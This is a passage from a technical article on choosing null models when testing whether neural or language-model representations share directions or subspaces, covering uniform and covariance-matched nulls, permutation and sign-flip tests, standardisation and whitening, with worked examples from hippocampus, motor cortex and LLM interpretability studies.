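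The two periods were related despite the low index. A linear decoder predicted activity during movement from a two-dimensional summary of activity late in preparation, with an R² of 0.95 in one monkey and 0.97 in the other. Activity passed from one subspace to the other just before the movement began, and the eight reach directions kept their order.

### One overlap above one null and below the other

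In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position and gaze*, Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) applied the same index to people. Twenty-one patients with electrodes in the hippocampus used a joystick to chase moving prey on a screen, and in some sessions a predator chased them. The researchers mapped each neuron's average firing rate for each position of the patient's avatar on a six-by-six grid. They made similar maps for the positions of the prey, the predator and the patient's gaze.

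The top ten components of the self maps explained 70.7% of the variance in those maps but only 12.4% of the variance in the maps of the prey that the patient went on to catch. The alignment index was 0.15. We can work out what the uniform null would give. Ten random directions in a space of 726 neurons capture 10/726, or 1.4%, of the variance on average. An index of 0.15 from 12.4% implies that the best ten directions capture about 83%, so the expected index is 0.014/0.83, or about 0.02. The other comparisons work in the same way:

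| Maps compared with self | Neurons | Observed index | Expected under the uniform null |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen prey | 726 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Unchosen prey | 726 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Predator | 176 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Gaze | 152 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

Every observed index is above the uniform expectation, and the indices for the two kinds of prey are seven to nine times as high, so a researcher who used that null would report shared directions. Chericoni and colleagues instead drew 1,000 random ten-dimensional subspaces from the covariance of the two sets of maps combined, and found that all four indices were significantly below this second null (p < 0.001). They describe the observed subspaces as more orthogonal than expected by chance.

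Both results are correct. They differ because the combined covariance already contains the directions of both maps. Suppose the self and prey maps each varied equally in ten dimensions of their own, with no overlap. The combined covariance would then have twenty equal dimensions, and a random ten-dimensional subspace of these would capture half the variance of either map. The null would be 0.5 and the observed index would be 0. Two unrelated sets of maps in a space of 726 neurons would have an index of about 0.02, also well below such a null. The test therefore rejects the idea that both maps use a common set of directions, but it does not show that the hippocampus keeps them further apart than unrelated maps would be. The same caution applies to claims of active misalignment in the motor cortex.

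Noise may also have lowered the indices. Chericoni and colleagues split the trials in half 500 times and correlated the covariance matrices of the maps. The two estimates of the self covariance agreed better than self and unchosen prey did in every split, but better than self and chosen prey did in only 48% of splits. Half the trials were evidently too few to distinguish self from chosen prey by this measure, although the comparison is not quite fair because the self and prey maps came from the same trials and so shared noise.

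### Choosing the activations behind Σ

The null depends on token position because the participation ratio does. In Llama-3.1-8B, unrelated directions would have typical cosines of 0.10 at the last token of the user's request and 0.31 at the token before the reply. A null that pools all positions would be wrong for both, so Σ should come from activations with the same layer, positions and preprocessing as the directions under test.

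If the researcher subtracted means when extracting the directions, they should centre Σ too, or the random draws will all line up with the common mean. Some quantities don't depend on centring. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) studies the unembedding, the matrix that turns a model's final activation into a score for each possible next token. Adding the same vector to every row of this matrix raises all the scores equally and leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. The paper's measure of shared structure depends only on those probabilities, so centring did not change it, although cosines between the rows did require centring.

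Researchers can also estimate Σ separately for each condition and draw one random subspace from each covariance. In the example with two sets of ten dimensions, the null value would then be 0 instead of 0.5. This null accounts for the directions in which each condition's activity varies, so researchers can use it to test whether two concept directions align more than the general activity of the two conditions does. They cannot use it to test the top principal components themselves, because the two covariances already determine how much those overlap.

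### Matching the way the directions were extracted

Drawing from Σ imitates a difference of class means. Linear probes behave differently. Suppose we fit a probe by least squares to labels that have nothing to do with the activations. Its weight vector has covariance proportional to Σ⁻¹, because a small change in activation along a low-variance direction requires a large weight to affect the prediction. The weights then point mostly along the directions where the activations vary least. Many probes use ridge regression, which adds a penalty c on large weights, and the covariance becomes proportional to

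(Σ + cI)⁻¹ Σ (Σ + cI)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. With a weak penalty, this is close to Σ⁻¹. With a strong penalty, it is close to Σ. Shuffling the labels and refitting the probe produces the right covariance without any formula.

Park and colleagues' probe subspaces were 60° to 80° apart in the middle layers, compared with a uniform baseline of 88.7°. In the earlier example with twenty strong directions, three-dimensional subspaces drawn from Σ would have a mean angle of roughly 75°, so most of that range would be unremarkable. But 75° is the right comparison only if the penalty on their probes was strong enough to favour high-variance directions.

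Firing rates also change slowly, so two directions estimated a fraction of a second apart will be similar for that reason alone. Random draws of single directions do not reproduce this similarity. Kimmel and colleagues faced this problem when they measured how long the direction for a variable, such as the size of an offered reward, stayed the same during a trial. Shuffling the time points keeps the correlations between neurons but destroys the smoothness over time, and shuffling the task conditions does the reverse.

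Kimmel and colleagues used the tensor maximum entropy method, which generates whole artificial datasets. *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* describes the method formally. The data form a three-dimensional table of times, neurons and stimuli. The method finds the probability distribution with the highest entropy, meaning the least additional structure, that matches the real data's means and whichever covariances the researcher chooses across times, neurons or stimuli. Kimmel and colleagues matched the covariances across neurons and times, generated 1,000 datasets, and re-estimated the directions in each. *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour* used such artificial data to set a lower bound on how well activity from different animals can be aligned.

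For a language model, the three dimensions could be token positions, coordinates and texts. The method would suit testing claims that a concept keeps the same direction throughout a text. It is less useful for comparing principal components, because all the artificial datasets have nearly the same covariance across coordinates and therefore nearly the same components.

### When one direction dominates the null

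Reblitz-Richardson used covariance-matched nulls to test whether a model's direction for refusing a request lies inside a moral subspace. Three differences of class means, computed from texts with moral content, spanned that subspace. The measure was the projection, the length of the part of a unit vector that lies inside the subspace, and its square is the overlap score.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the 95th percentile of the projection for random draws was 0.92, so a refusal direction would have to lie almost entirely inside the moral subspace to exceed it. The 95th percentile of the cosine between two random draws was 0.995 in Qwen and 0.90 in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.26 in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the difference to massive activations, which give Qwen and Llama, but not OLMo, a single dominant coordinate.

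The variance in that one coordinate is too small to explain the nulls by itself. Assume that one direction holds a given share of the variance and that the rest is spread evenly over thousands of dimensions:

| Model | Share of the largest coordinate | 95th percentile of the cosine if that coordinate varied alone | Reported 95th percentile | Share of the top direction needed to produce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
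| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0.49 | 0.90 | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 0.74 | 0.995 | 99% |

A top direction with 82% of the variance gives a participation ratio of 1.5, and one with 99% gives 1.0. These match the ratios Reblitz-Richardson reports, so the nulls and the ratios probably describe the same activations. The coordinate shares are consistent with these ratios if other coordinates rise and fall with the largest one. Otherwise, the shares must come from a different sample of tokens.

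A saturated null does not always have a high value. In Llama, the 95th percentile of the projection was only 0.36, even though most random draws pointed in nearly the same direction. The moral subspace is probably far from that dominant direction, so nearly every draw has a similar, moderate projection. Reblitz-Richardson recommends checking whether the null is close to its maximum, but this would miss the problem in Llama's projection null. The cosine between pairs of draws reveals the problem in both models.

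### A positive control below the null

A positive control is a comparison known to involve sharing. Reblitz-Richardson left out one moral direction at a time and projected it onto the moral subspace. If the test works, these projections should be clearly above the null.

At the token just before the reply in OLMo, moral directions had projections of 0.40 to 0.47 onto the moral subspace, below the null's 95th percentile of 0.557. The null is high because the participation ratio is only 14.7, so a typical random direction would have a projection of about √(3/14.7) = 0.45 onto any three-dimensional subspace. Massive activations cannot be the cause, as the largest coordinate at this token holds 0.2% of the variance. Since moral directions project onto the moral subspace about as much as random ones do, a low projection for refusal would not show that refusal is separate from morality.

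The test can still be valid when the participation ratio is low. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, had a ratio of 12.8 at the corresponding token after standardisation, but its positive control of 0.53 exceeded the null of 0.48. Reblitz-Richardson therefore treats the positive control as the deciding check.

The same caution applies to low overlaps. In OLMo, the refusal direction and a direction for moral judgment had a cosine of no more than 0.10 at this token, where the 95th percentile of the null was 0.41. If the null cosines are roughly normal, more than a third of random pairs would be at least as close to perpendicular. Unrelated directions would therefore also produce this result, which Reblitz-Richardson interprets as active separation.

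Positive controls can come from a different system. In *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills*, Amematsro, Trautmann and colleagues (2025) had monkeys press a handle with varying force and computed the alignment index between groups of force patterns. The index ranged from 0.14 to 0.81 in the motor cortex. In motor units (the muscle fibres that single nerve cells control), whose activity mostly follows force, it averaged 0.85 and was always above 0.75.

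This shows that the index can detect sharing in the task, but the two populations differ in effective dimension. Four components explained 90% of the variance in the motor units, while it took more than 75 to explain as much in the cortex. A covariance-matched null would therefore be much higher for the motor units, and the difference in dimension alone could explain part of the gap between 0.85 and the cortical values.

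### Standardising and whitening

Reblitz-Richardson's main fix for massive activations is to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, then extract the directions and the null again. The standard deviations are computed from tokens at matching positions, excluding the tokens that carry massive activations. The neuroscience studies already included a similar scaling step, which is skipped when the null is applied to raw language-model activations. Elsayed and colleagues scaled each neuron by approximately its range of firing rates, and Chericoni and colleagues scaled every neuron to unit variance.

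Standardisation can change the cosine between two directions. Suppose one coordinate has a variance of 100 and another a variance of 1, and two concept directions are proportional to (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, 10 for the first and 1 for the second, turns the directions into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular.

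Standardisation does not remove the correlations between coordinates. These correlations hardly matter for massive activations, because three extreme coordinates that always move together would form a direction with a variance of only 3 after standardisation, out of a total of 4,096. They matter more when the unevenness in variance is spread over many ordinary coordinates. At the token before OLMo's reply, for example, standardising reduced the null only from 0.557 to 0.52.

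As a check, Reblitz-Richardson also tried removing every coordinate with more than 5% of the variance. After standardisation, refusal had a projection of 0.20 onto the moral subspace, compared with 0.10 for the control directions. After removal of the large coordinates, refusal had 0.21, compared with 0.45 to 0.55 for the controls. Refusal's projection barely changed, but it was above the controls with one method and below them with the other. The same conflict appeared in Llama. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that no adjustment to the null can settle such a case, and recommends testing at another token position or with a different prompt format.

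Whitening goes further than standardisation by multiplying the activations by Σ^(−1/2), which removes all correlations and gives every direction equal variance. Differences of class means are multiplied by the same matrix, but probe weights are multiplied by Σ^(1/2) to keep the probe's predictions unchanged. For unrelated labels, both kinds of direction then have uniformly random orientations, so the formulas for the uniform null apply.

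Whitening changes the observed overlap as well as the null, because weak directions count as much as strong ones. A direction with one ten-thousandth of the typical variance is stretched a hundredfold, along with its noise. With 2,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions, at least 2,096 directions have no measured variance, so Σ^(−1/2) does not exist. Researchers can add a small constant to every eigenvalue or whiten only the leading principal directions, but the overlap may depend on the constant or the number of directions they choose. Standardisation can similarly remove differences in variance that reflect a real concept.

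### When Σ contains the shared signal

The main objection to this null is that a shared concept contributes to the activation covariance. If it contributes enough, the random draws will point towards it too, and real sharing will look like chance.

If the activation covariance Σ is computed from the same prompts as the concept direction, the concept itself can contribute much of the variance. With equal numbers of examples in two classes, the total variance includes a quarter of the squared distance between the class means. In Varshney's data, from a model with 1,536 dimensions, the mean activations for harmful and harmless prompts were 33 to 61 times the per-coordinate standard deviation apart. This difference would account for 15% to 38% of the variance in a covariance computed from both classes together. At 38%, even if the remaining variance were spread equally across all directions,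 5% of random pairs drawn from that covariance would have a cosine above 0.55 in absolute value. Two refusal directions with a cosine of 0.5 would then fail the test, but only because the difference between harmful and harmless prompts had raised the null.

The simplest remedy is to subtract each class's mean before computing Σ. This removes the difference between the class means but keeps the variation within each class, including massive activations. Projecting the concept direction out of the activations is riskier, because if that direction lies partly along a massive activation, the projection also removes some of the anisotropy that the null should reproduce, and the test then rejects the null too easily.

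A researcher can instead estimate Σ at the same layer and position from separate texts that do not vary in the tested concept. This also keeps sampling errors in the data that produced the directions out of the null. The texts should resemble the original prompts in other respects, such as length and format, or the null will omit variation that the real directions may reflect.

It helps to report the null both with and without the concept's contribution to the activation covariance Σ. If the observed overlap exceeds both nulls, the conclusion does not depend on how the concept contributed to Σ. If it exceeds only the lower one, the conclusion depends on whether the removed variance is part of the claimed sharing.

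*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* shows how much the choice of null can matter, using a null that preserves lengths instead of a covariance. The paper assigns each word a displacement, which has a length and a direction. The leading six-dimensional subspaces of models from different families overlapped at 0.698. Shuffling the words gave a null of only 0.025, but keeping the length of each word's displacement and randomising only its direction gave 0.636, leaving an excess of 0.063 (95% interval 0.056 to 0.070). About nine tenths of the overlap therefore follows from which words have large displacements. If the claim is about shared directions, the null should include that part. However, if two models independently learned to give the same words large displacements, the agreement in lengths would also be a form of sharing.

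## Permutation tests within one activation space

A permutation test avoids most of the work of building a covariance-matched null, which requires a researcher to choose the activations used to estimate Σ and imitate the extraction method with random draws. In a permutation test, the researcher shuffles the part of the data that the claim is about, keeps everything else fixed, and reruns the whole extraction. If the claim is that the directions for two concepts overlap, the researcher shuffles the labels.

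### Shuffling the labels and extracting again

For two concepts with a labelled dataset each, the test has four steps:

1. Extract both directions or subspaces with the true labels and compute the overlap score.
2. Within each dataset, reassign the labels to the examples at random, keeping the size of each class.
3. Repeat everything that used the labels, including any choice of k, and compute the overlap score again.
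4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and compare the observed score with the results.

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) applies this rule to probe scores. Its main control permutes only the labels and keeps the prompts, estimator, layer and token-pooling method fixed. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) likewise reran its probes on the same 20 train–test splits after each shuffle of the scores. As a control for removing the real direction from the activations, it also removed directions learned from shuffled scores. These match the real direction better than uniformly random ones do, because the same fitting procedure produced them.

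Step 3 is easy to do incompletely. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) studied 75 social roles at five levels from micro to macro, and built an axis from the contrast between the two lowest and the two highest levels. Shuffling only the roles' levels, with this axis kept fixed, gave strong evidence that the roles lie in order along it. Rebuilding the axis after each of 20,000 shuffles gave weaker evidence. An axis built to separate two groups will separate them to some extent even if the grouping is arbitrary, especially if there are more dimensions than examples. A null that keeps the axis fixed does not account for this separation.

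### Exchangeability and the p-value

Examples are exchangeable under the null hypothesis if reassigning their labels would leave the probability of the data unchanged. The true labelling is then one of many equally likely labellings, so its score is equally likely to have any rank among the shuffled scores. This justifies the earlier formula p = (1 + m) / (K + 1), where K is now the number of permutations and m is the number that score at least as high as the true labelling. The added ones count the true labelling itself. If the examples are exchangeable, the test is valid for any sample size and any distribution of activations, including the heavy-tailed ones for which the Marchenko–Pastur law fails.

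The number of permutations limits how small p can be. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) used 20 permutations per category to test whether a small language model's output weights encode categories of word meaning. The smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or about 0.048, so a result was significant at 0.05 only if it beat all 20 shuffles. With a Bonferroni correction for even two comparisons, no result could have been significant. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) used 2,000 permutations for one of its measures. The smallest possible p-value was therefore about 0.0005, which could remain significant after a correction across the study's fourteen models.

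Drawing more permutations cannot lower the smallest possible p-value if the data allow only a few distinct arrangements. In another test, the same study flipped the signs of results from twelve grids of images and evaluated all 2¹² = 4,096 combinations, so p could be as low as 0.0002. A researcher might instead test whether persona subspaces overlap more than style subspaces across four domains by randomly swapping the two labels within each domain. This allows only 16 arrangements, so p cannot fall below 0.0625, however large the difference is.

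### Why shuffled labels reproduce anisotropy

Take N activations, n₁ in one class and n₂ in the other, with overall mean μ and covariance Σ (computed with N − 1 in the denominator). After shuffling, the first class is a random sample of n₁ of the N activations. The mean x̄₁ of such a sample has covariance (1/n₁ − 1/N)Σ. The overall mean does not change, so a shift in one class mean forces an opposite shift in the other, and

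x̄₁ − x̄₂ = (N/n₂)(x̄₁ − μ)

The covariance of the difference is therefore

(N/n₂)² (1/n₁ − 1/N) Σ = (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) Σ

The factor in front changes only the length of the difference. With enough examples in each class, the difference is also roughly normal, so its direction is a covariance-matched draw, obtained without estimating Σ. In the earlier space with twenty strong directions, the cosine between two directions from shuffled labels would have a standard deviation of about 0.18, compared with 0.016 under the uniform null.

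Refitting also adapts the null to other extraction methods, such as the probes discussed above.

The test shares a weakness with covariance-matched nulls. The difference between the classes contributes to Σ, so shuffled directions tend to align with the real one. This explains why the cosines between the sign-randomised directions and the real direction in Luo and colleagues' study had a standard deviation as large as 0.577. Randomly flipping the sign of each pair's difference cancels their average but preserves the size of each difference along the real direction. The standard deviation implies that roughly a third to a half of the differences' squared length lies along that direction. The remedy is again to subtract the class means before shuffling (or the average difference before flipping signs), although this makes the test approximate.

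### What a rejection means

Strictly, the null hypothesis is that neither set of labels is related to the activations. This can be false even when nothing is shared, because two concepts can each have a clear direction that is unrelated to the other's. The cosine between those directions may not be distributed like the cosine between directions computed from shuffled labels. The p-value is therefore exact when the labels are unrelated to the activations, but only a useful approximation when the concepts are merely unrelated to each other.

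*Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026) uses two permutation tests to compare the directions along which words' emotional ratings increase in two languages. The first shuffles the ratings within each language and refits both directions, which gives cosines between them centred on zero. A small p-value shows only that the directions are more aligned than shuffled ratings would make them, which is weaker than the paper's interpretation that the two languages recover the same dimension.

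The second test pools the words, shuffles their language labels, and fits one direction per group. The shuffled groups are random halves of one pool, so the null cosines are close to 1 and serve as a noise ceiling. An observed cosine well below them is evidence that the directions differ. A result can be significant in both tests, which would mean that the two languages have related but different directions. The second test requires the words to be exchangeable between languages in every other respect. If the embeddings vary in different ways in the two languages, the fitted directions could differ for that reason alone.

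### When examples cannot trade places

Many interpretability datasets consist of matched pairs, such as a polite and a rude wording of the same request. The topic affects both members of a pair equally, so it cancels when the difference is taken with the true labels. If the permutation can move labels between pairs, the topic no longer cancels, and the null directions contain topic variance that the real directions do not.

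Suppose topics account for 80% of the variance, spread evenly over 100 dimensions, and differences in wording account for the other 20%, spread evenly over ten. With free shuffling, unrelated directions have a typical cosine of about 0.10. The errors in the real directions come only from the ten wording dimensions, so their typical cosine is 1/√10, or 0.32. If neither concept had any real effect, more than half of such comparisons would be significant at the 5% level. Free shuffling can also overestimate the typical cosine. If the topics varied in only three dimensions and the wording in 100, it would give about 0.4 when the correct value is 0.1, and it would hide real sharing. Swapping the labels only within pairs, which is the same as flipping the signs of the pairs' differences, solves both problems.

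Templates cause a similar problem. Suppose a researcher fills in ten sentence templates 50 times each, with five templates per class. The difference between the class means then reflects differences between the two sets of templates. Free shuffling spreads every template over both classes, so the templates' contribution to the variance of the difference is fifty times too small. The researcher should shuffle labels between whole templates instead. This leaves only 252 arrangements, and reversing all the labels reverses the direction without changing its squared cosine with any fixed direction, so there are 126 different squared cosines. If every template appears in both classes, the researcher should shuffle labels within templates.

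When the samples are tokens and each text has one label, the permutation should move all of a text's tokens together. If the labels vary within a text and tend to come in runs, the researcher can shuffle blocks of tokens longer than the range of the correlation, or slide the whole sequence of labels along the text.

Labels can also be tied to a property that is not part of the claim, such as wording. For two datasets discussed in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, a classifier that used only the words in each prompt, ignoring their order, scored 0.993. Shuffling labels freely breaks their links to both wording and meaning, so the test cannot show which one produced an overlap. A restricted shuffle preserves the link to the unwanted property by exchanging labels only among items that are similar in that property. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* shuffled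 category labels only among words of similar length. *Learning to Read Out* shuffled within groups of tokens that matched in frequency, length, the size of their weight vectors, spacing and type of character.

Such restrictions reduce the test's power. If nearly all the harmful prompts in a dataset are longer than the harmless ones, shuffling within length groups can change few labels, and every null direction will still contain most of the real difference. The test then cannot separate harmfulness from length, and the researcher needs prompts that are better matched in length.

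The Freedman–Lane method controls for continuous nuisance variables without dividing them into groups. It regresses the outcome on the nuisance variables, shuffles the residuals, adds them back to the fitted values and repeats the analysis. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* used it on 180 comparisons from four small models, shuffling only within blocks that had the same pair of models and the same objective. How strongly two models shared a direction remained associated with how much the direction affected their outputs (adjusted p = 0.001), but its association with meaning was only marginal (adjusted p = 0.074).

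### Sign flips need independent units

A sign-flip test is valid only if each difference could have been reversed independently of the others. Nadaf used this test in the model's weight space, with cosines between a candidate direction and the gradient of a behavioural score on each of many test items. Nadaf argues that under the null hypothesis, the difference between two conditions on the same item is symmetric about zero, which makes the test exact. But symmetry for each item doesn't make the differences independent. Every item is compared with the same candidate directions, so if the items' gradients are similar, their differences will tend to have the same sign.

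In Nadaf's random control, a random vector of plus and minus ones had an average cosine of 2.86 × 10⁻⁶ with the gradients (95% interval 1.63 × 10⁻⁶ to 4.06 × 10⁻⁶). The interval excludes zero even though the vector has nothing to do with the behaviour. A cosine this small has no practical importance, but it would be significant in a test that flipped each item's sign separately. A safer null would draw many random vectors and compute the average cosine for each.

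### Comparing a probe with a difference of means

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, combined shuffled labels with split data. They tested whether two ways of extracting a concept's direction agree, as their theory of next-token prediction implies. For each of 27 contrasts between words, such as singular and plural or English and French, they calculated the average difference between the two kinds of word and trained a linear classifier to tell them apart. They scaled the vectors to length one and put the dot products of every difference with every classifier in a 27-by-27 table. Entries on the diagonal compare the two methods for the same concept.

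In the first version, both methods used the same words, so chance features of the sample could affect both directions and raise the diagonal. Liu and colleagues therefore calculated the differences from half of the word pairs and trained the classifiers on the other half. As a null, they trained the classifiers on permuted labels. They report that the diagonal remained high with split data but not in the null, for models from the Pythia and Llama-2 families and over several random splits. They found the same pattern for eight new contrasts, including positive against negative and toxic against neutral.

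Splitting removes shared sampling errors, while shuffling shows what the classifier would produce from these activations without the concept. The off-diagonal entries provide a further reference because they compare each concept with 26 others extracted in the same way. The result supports a narrow claim of sharing, that two methods find related directions for the same concept. The diagonal can stay below 1 even with perfect data, because a classifier gives less weight to dimensions that vary a lot within the classes, and its direction can therefore differ from the difference of means.

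### Shuffling something other than the labels

Researchers also shuffle or rotate other parts of the data, and the results can be very different nulls.

| Operation | What it keeps | What it destroys | Resulting null |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle labels, extract again | All activations and the extraction method | The link between labels and activations | Covariance-matched |
| Flip signs of pair differences | Each difference, apart from its sign | The differences' common direction | Matched to the pair differences |
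| Shuffle each coordinate across examples | Every coordinate's values | Correlations between coordinates | Matched to single coordinates only |
| Shuffle the coordinates of one direction | The sizes of its entries | Which coordinates are large | Close to uniform on average |
| Shuffle vocabulary items | The set of word vectors | Which vector belongs to which word | Close to uniform in the space of words |
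| Rotate one subspace at random | Its dimension | Its orientation | Exactly uniform |

Randomly rotating a subspace gives the same null as drawing one uniformly at random. If every rotation is equally likely, the rotated subspace is equally likely to have any orientation, whatever its original orientation. The expected overlap is therefore m/d again, however uneven the activations are. Rotating one dataset's activations and extracting the subspace again gives the same null, because differences of means and principal components rotate with the data.

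Shuffling coordinates keeps a direction's entries but loses which coordinate each one belongs to. If the entries of two directions average zero, randomly reordering one of them gives an expected squared cosine of exactly 1/(d − 1), almost the same as the 1/d expected for uniformly random directions. Suppose that a massive activation gives two unrelated directions an entry of 0.9 in the same coordinate, which alone contributes 0.81 to their cosine. In 4,096 dimensions, a shuffle has only a 1 in 4,096 chance of putting the two large entries in the same place, so the alignment would seem highly significant.

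Shuffling each coordinate across examples and extracting the directions again preserves massive coordinates, but it misses unevenness that comes from correlations between ordinary coordinates, like the unevenness Reblitz-Richardson found at the token before OLMo's reply.

A uniform null can be harder to beat than a shuffled-label null. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* also compared its probe scores with those of a sequence of isotropic random directions, in which neighbouring directions had the same correlation as in the real sequence, 0.89. The real scores fell below the isotropic level in six of seven models but below the shuffled-label level in only three. Correlation fell faster with distance in the random sequence, which gave it a larger effective number of independent chances to produce a high maximum. The paper treats the shuffled-label control as primary, partly because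 a higher null makes it easier to claim that a probe has failed.

### Keeping the size of each word's displacement

*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* shows how shuffling vocabulary items can repeat the uniform null's error. In the paper, Dario Picozzi compared models by how small changes to their final activations alter next-word probabilities. The models have different activation spaces but a common vocabulary, so these effects can be compared directly.

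For a given text, Picozzi took the six directions in each model to which the output is most sensitive. Moving the activation along each one raises or lowers the probability of every word, so each word has six numbers, one for each direction. These six numbers form the word's displacement. Its length is how much the word's probability moves, and its direction is the mixture of the six changes that moves it. Across all words, the numbers form six columns, which span a six-dimensional subspace in a space with one coordinate per word.

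These subspaces overlapped at 0.698 between model families. The null overlap was 0.025 when words were shuffled and 0.636 when displacements kept their lengths but had random directions. Shuffling words in this space shuffles the coordinates, which moves the large displacements to arbitrary words. The stricter, random-direction null keeps them on their original words, and the observed overlap exceeds it by 0.063, or about 9% of the raw overlap.

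A null as high as 0.636 is less surprising if a few words account for most of the displacement. If only six words moved, six directions would cover them completely, and two models that moved the same six words would overlap at 1 regardless of the directions in which the words moved. If twelve words moved equally, random directions would give an average overlap of 6/12, or 0.5. An even spread over nine or ten words would give about 0.636.

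Picozzi attributes the other 91% to the models' similar output distributions. The reason lies in how a language model computes probabilities. If the final activation changes by a small amount δ, the probability pₐ of word a changes by

pₐ (wₐ − w̄) · δ

where wₐ is the word's row in the unembedding matrix and w̄ is the average row, weighted by probability. A word with almost no probability can hardly move, so models that expect the same words will have large displacements for the same words. They would do so even if their six directions mixed those words in unrelated ways. Picozzi states that the shared lengths follow from the output distributions alone, which goes slightly too far. The formula also contains the distance between wₐ and w̄, so some of the agreement in length may come from the unembedding weights.

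The remaining 9% has a pattern that is not visible in the raw overlap. When Picozzi grouped the sensitive directions by rank, the raw overlap was nearly the same in every group, but the excess over the stricter null fell from 0.080 in the leading group to 0.013 beyond the ninetieth direction. The excess was also larger within a model family (0.088) than between families (0.064), while sharing a tokenizer made no difference by itself (0.061).

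### Shared components across tasks

In *DECODESHARE*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that a model uses in many tasks while it generates an answer. They collected activations from eight benchmarks, including arithmetic and commonsense questions, and subtracted each task's mean. They ran PCA on the pooled activations and kept enough components to explain 95% of the variance. For each task, they divided the variance along each component by the total variance across the kept components. A component counted as shared if this fraction was at least 0.001 in all eight tasks. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, 109 of 2,989 components met this criterion, and in three other models 73 to 124 did.

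Two null models, a within-task permutation and an orthogonal scramble followed by re-estimation, both gave counts near zero. None of the 2,000 permutations or 200 scrambles reached the observed count in any of the four models, so the p-values were the smallest these tests could give, about 0.0005 for the permutations and 0.005 for the scrambles.

Shao and colleagues do not describe the two procedures in detail. The first presumably shuffles each task's variance shares among the components. If so, the null count must be near zero for any data. The shares add up to 1, so at most 1,000 components can have a share of at least 0.001 in any one task. After independent shuffling, the chance that a given component among 2,989 reaches that share in all eight tasks is at most (1,000/2,989)⁸, and the expected number of such components is less than 0.5. Real components are sorted by their variance in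 the pooled data, so the leading ones will have large shares in most tasks if the tasks have similar anisotropy. The test can therefore reject this null even if the tasks share nothing beyond common high-variance directions.

The scramble is the more demanding test. It presumably rotates each task's activations at random and runs the pooled PCA again, which keeps each task's eigenvalues but destroys any alignment between tasks. The difference between the nulls became visible when Shao and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.0003 and required a component to reach it in only eight of 13 tasks:

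| Model | Shared components | Share of all components kept | p, permutation | p, scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 670 | 24% | 0.0005 | 1.0 |
| Falcon-7B | 530 | 21% | 0.0005 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,163 | 46% | 0.0005 | 0.0099 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,389 | 57% | 0.0005 | 0.0099 |

A p-value of 1.0 means that every scrambled dataset had at least as many shared components as the real one. This could happen because the threshold is below 0.00036, the share each component would have if a task's variance were spread evenly over Llama-3.1-8B's 2,812 components. Mixing randomly rotated tasks evens out the variance, and many components can then exceed the threshold even though no alignment remains. Shao and colleagues conclude that the looser threshold no longer identifies a compact core, even in the two models that passed the test, and they keep 0.001 as their default.

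Under the stricter definition, which required a share of 0.001 in all 13 tasks, Shao and colleagues found no shared components in Llama-2-7B, compared with 35 if eight tasks were enough. In one layer of Llama-2-70B, only two of 4,018 components were shared, yet the result was significant under both nulls. When the null count is near zero, even a tiny observed count is significant, so papers have to report the size of the shared set with its p-value.

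Neither null shows that the model uses the shared components. Shao and colleagues tested this by removing those components from Llama-2-7B-Chat's activations during generation. Removing a randomly oriented subspace of the same dimension would take away much less, so they matched their controls for the amount removed. On a benchmark of commonsense questions, removing the shared components reduced accuracy from 51.7% to 21.7%. Accuracy was 47.8% after subtracting an equal amount along the same number of other components, and 54.0% after removing 1,843 other components. The effect was much smaller on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, where accuracy fell from 55.5% to 54.9%.

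## Comparing two networks that have different coordinates

The null models described so far are for comparing subspaces within one activation space. Two separately trained networks have no common coordinates, so researchers link them through shared inputs. They either compare how the two networks arrange the same inputs, or fit a map from one network's activations to the other's. Both methods can give high similarity scores for unrelated data, so each needs its own null models.

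### Why the angles are arbitrary

Suppose two networks each represent a concept in a 16-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional stream. Without changing any output, we could rotate one network, including its weights, until the subspaces coincide and the overlap score is 1, or until they are perpendicular and the score is 0. Random starting weights make the relative orientation close to random, so the score will usually be near the uniform value of 16/4,096, or about 0.004. Even a network and a randomly rotated copy of it would score about 0.004. If the networks have different widths, we cannot multiply their bases to compute a score.

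In practice, individual coordinates in one network correspond poorly to those in another. *SharedSAE* (2026), which trains one dictionary of features for several language models, paired each residual-stream coordinate with the most strongly correlated coordinate in another model. The median absolute correlation was 0.14.

*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* states that the same behaviour is compatible with any invertible linear change of coordinates, including stretches, which would make even the angles within one network arbitrary. Murphy and Brostow (2026) show in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* that normalisation layers remove most of this freedom. These layers rescale each activation to a fixed length, and the next linear layer can compensate only for rotations and uniform scaling. Angles within such a network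 are therefore meaningful, but the orientation of the whole space remains arbitrary.

### Measures that compare arrangements

Let X and Y again be the two networks' activation tables for the same n inputs, with dₓ and d_y columns. Each column holds one coordinate's values for all n inputs, so the columns of both tables are vectors in the same n-dimensional space, called the sample space, even if the networks have different widths. The measures below usually start by subtracting each column's mean.

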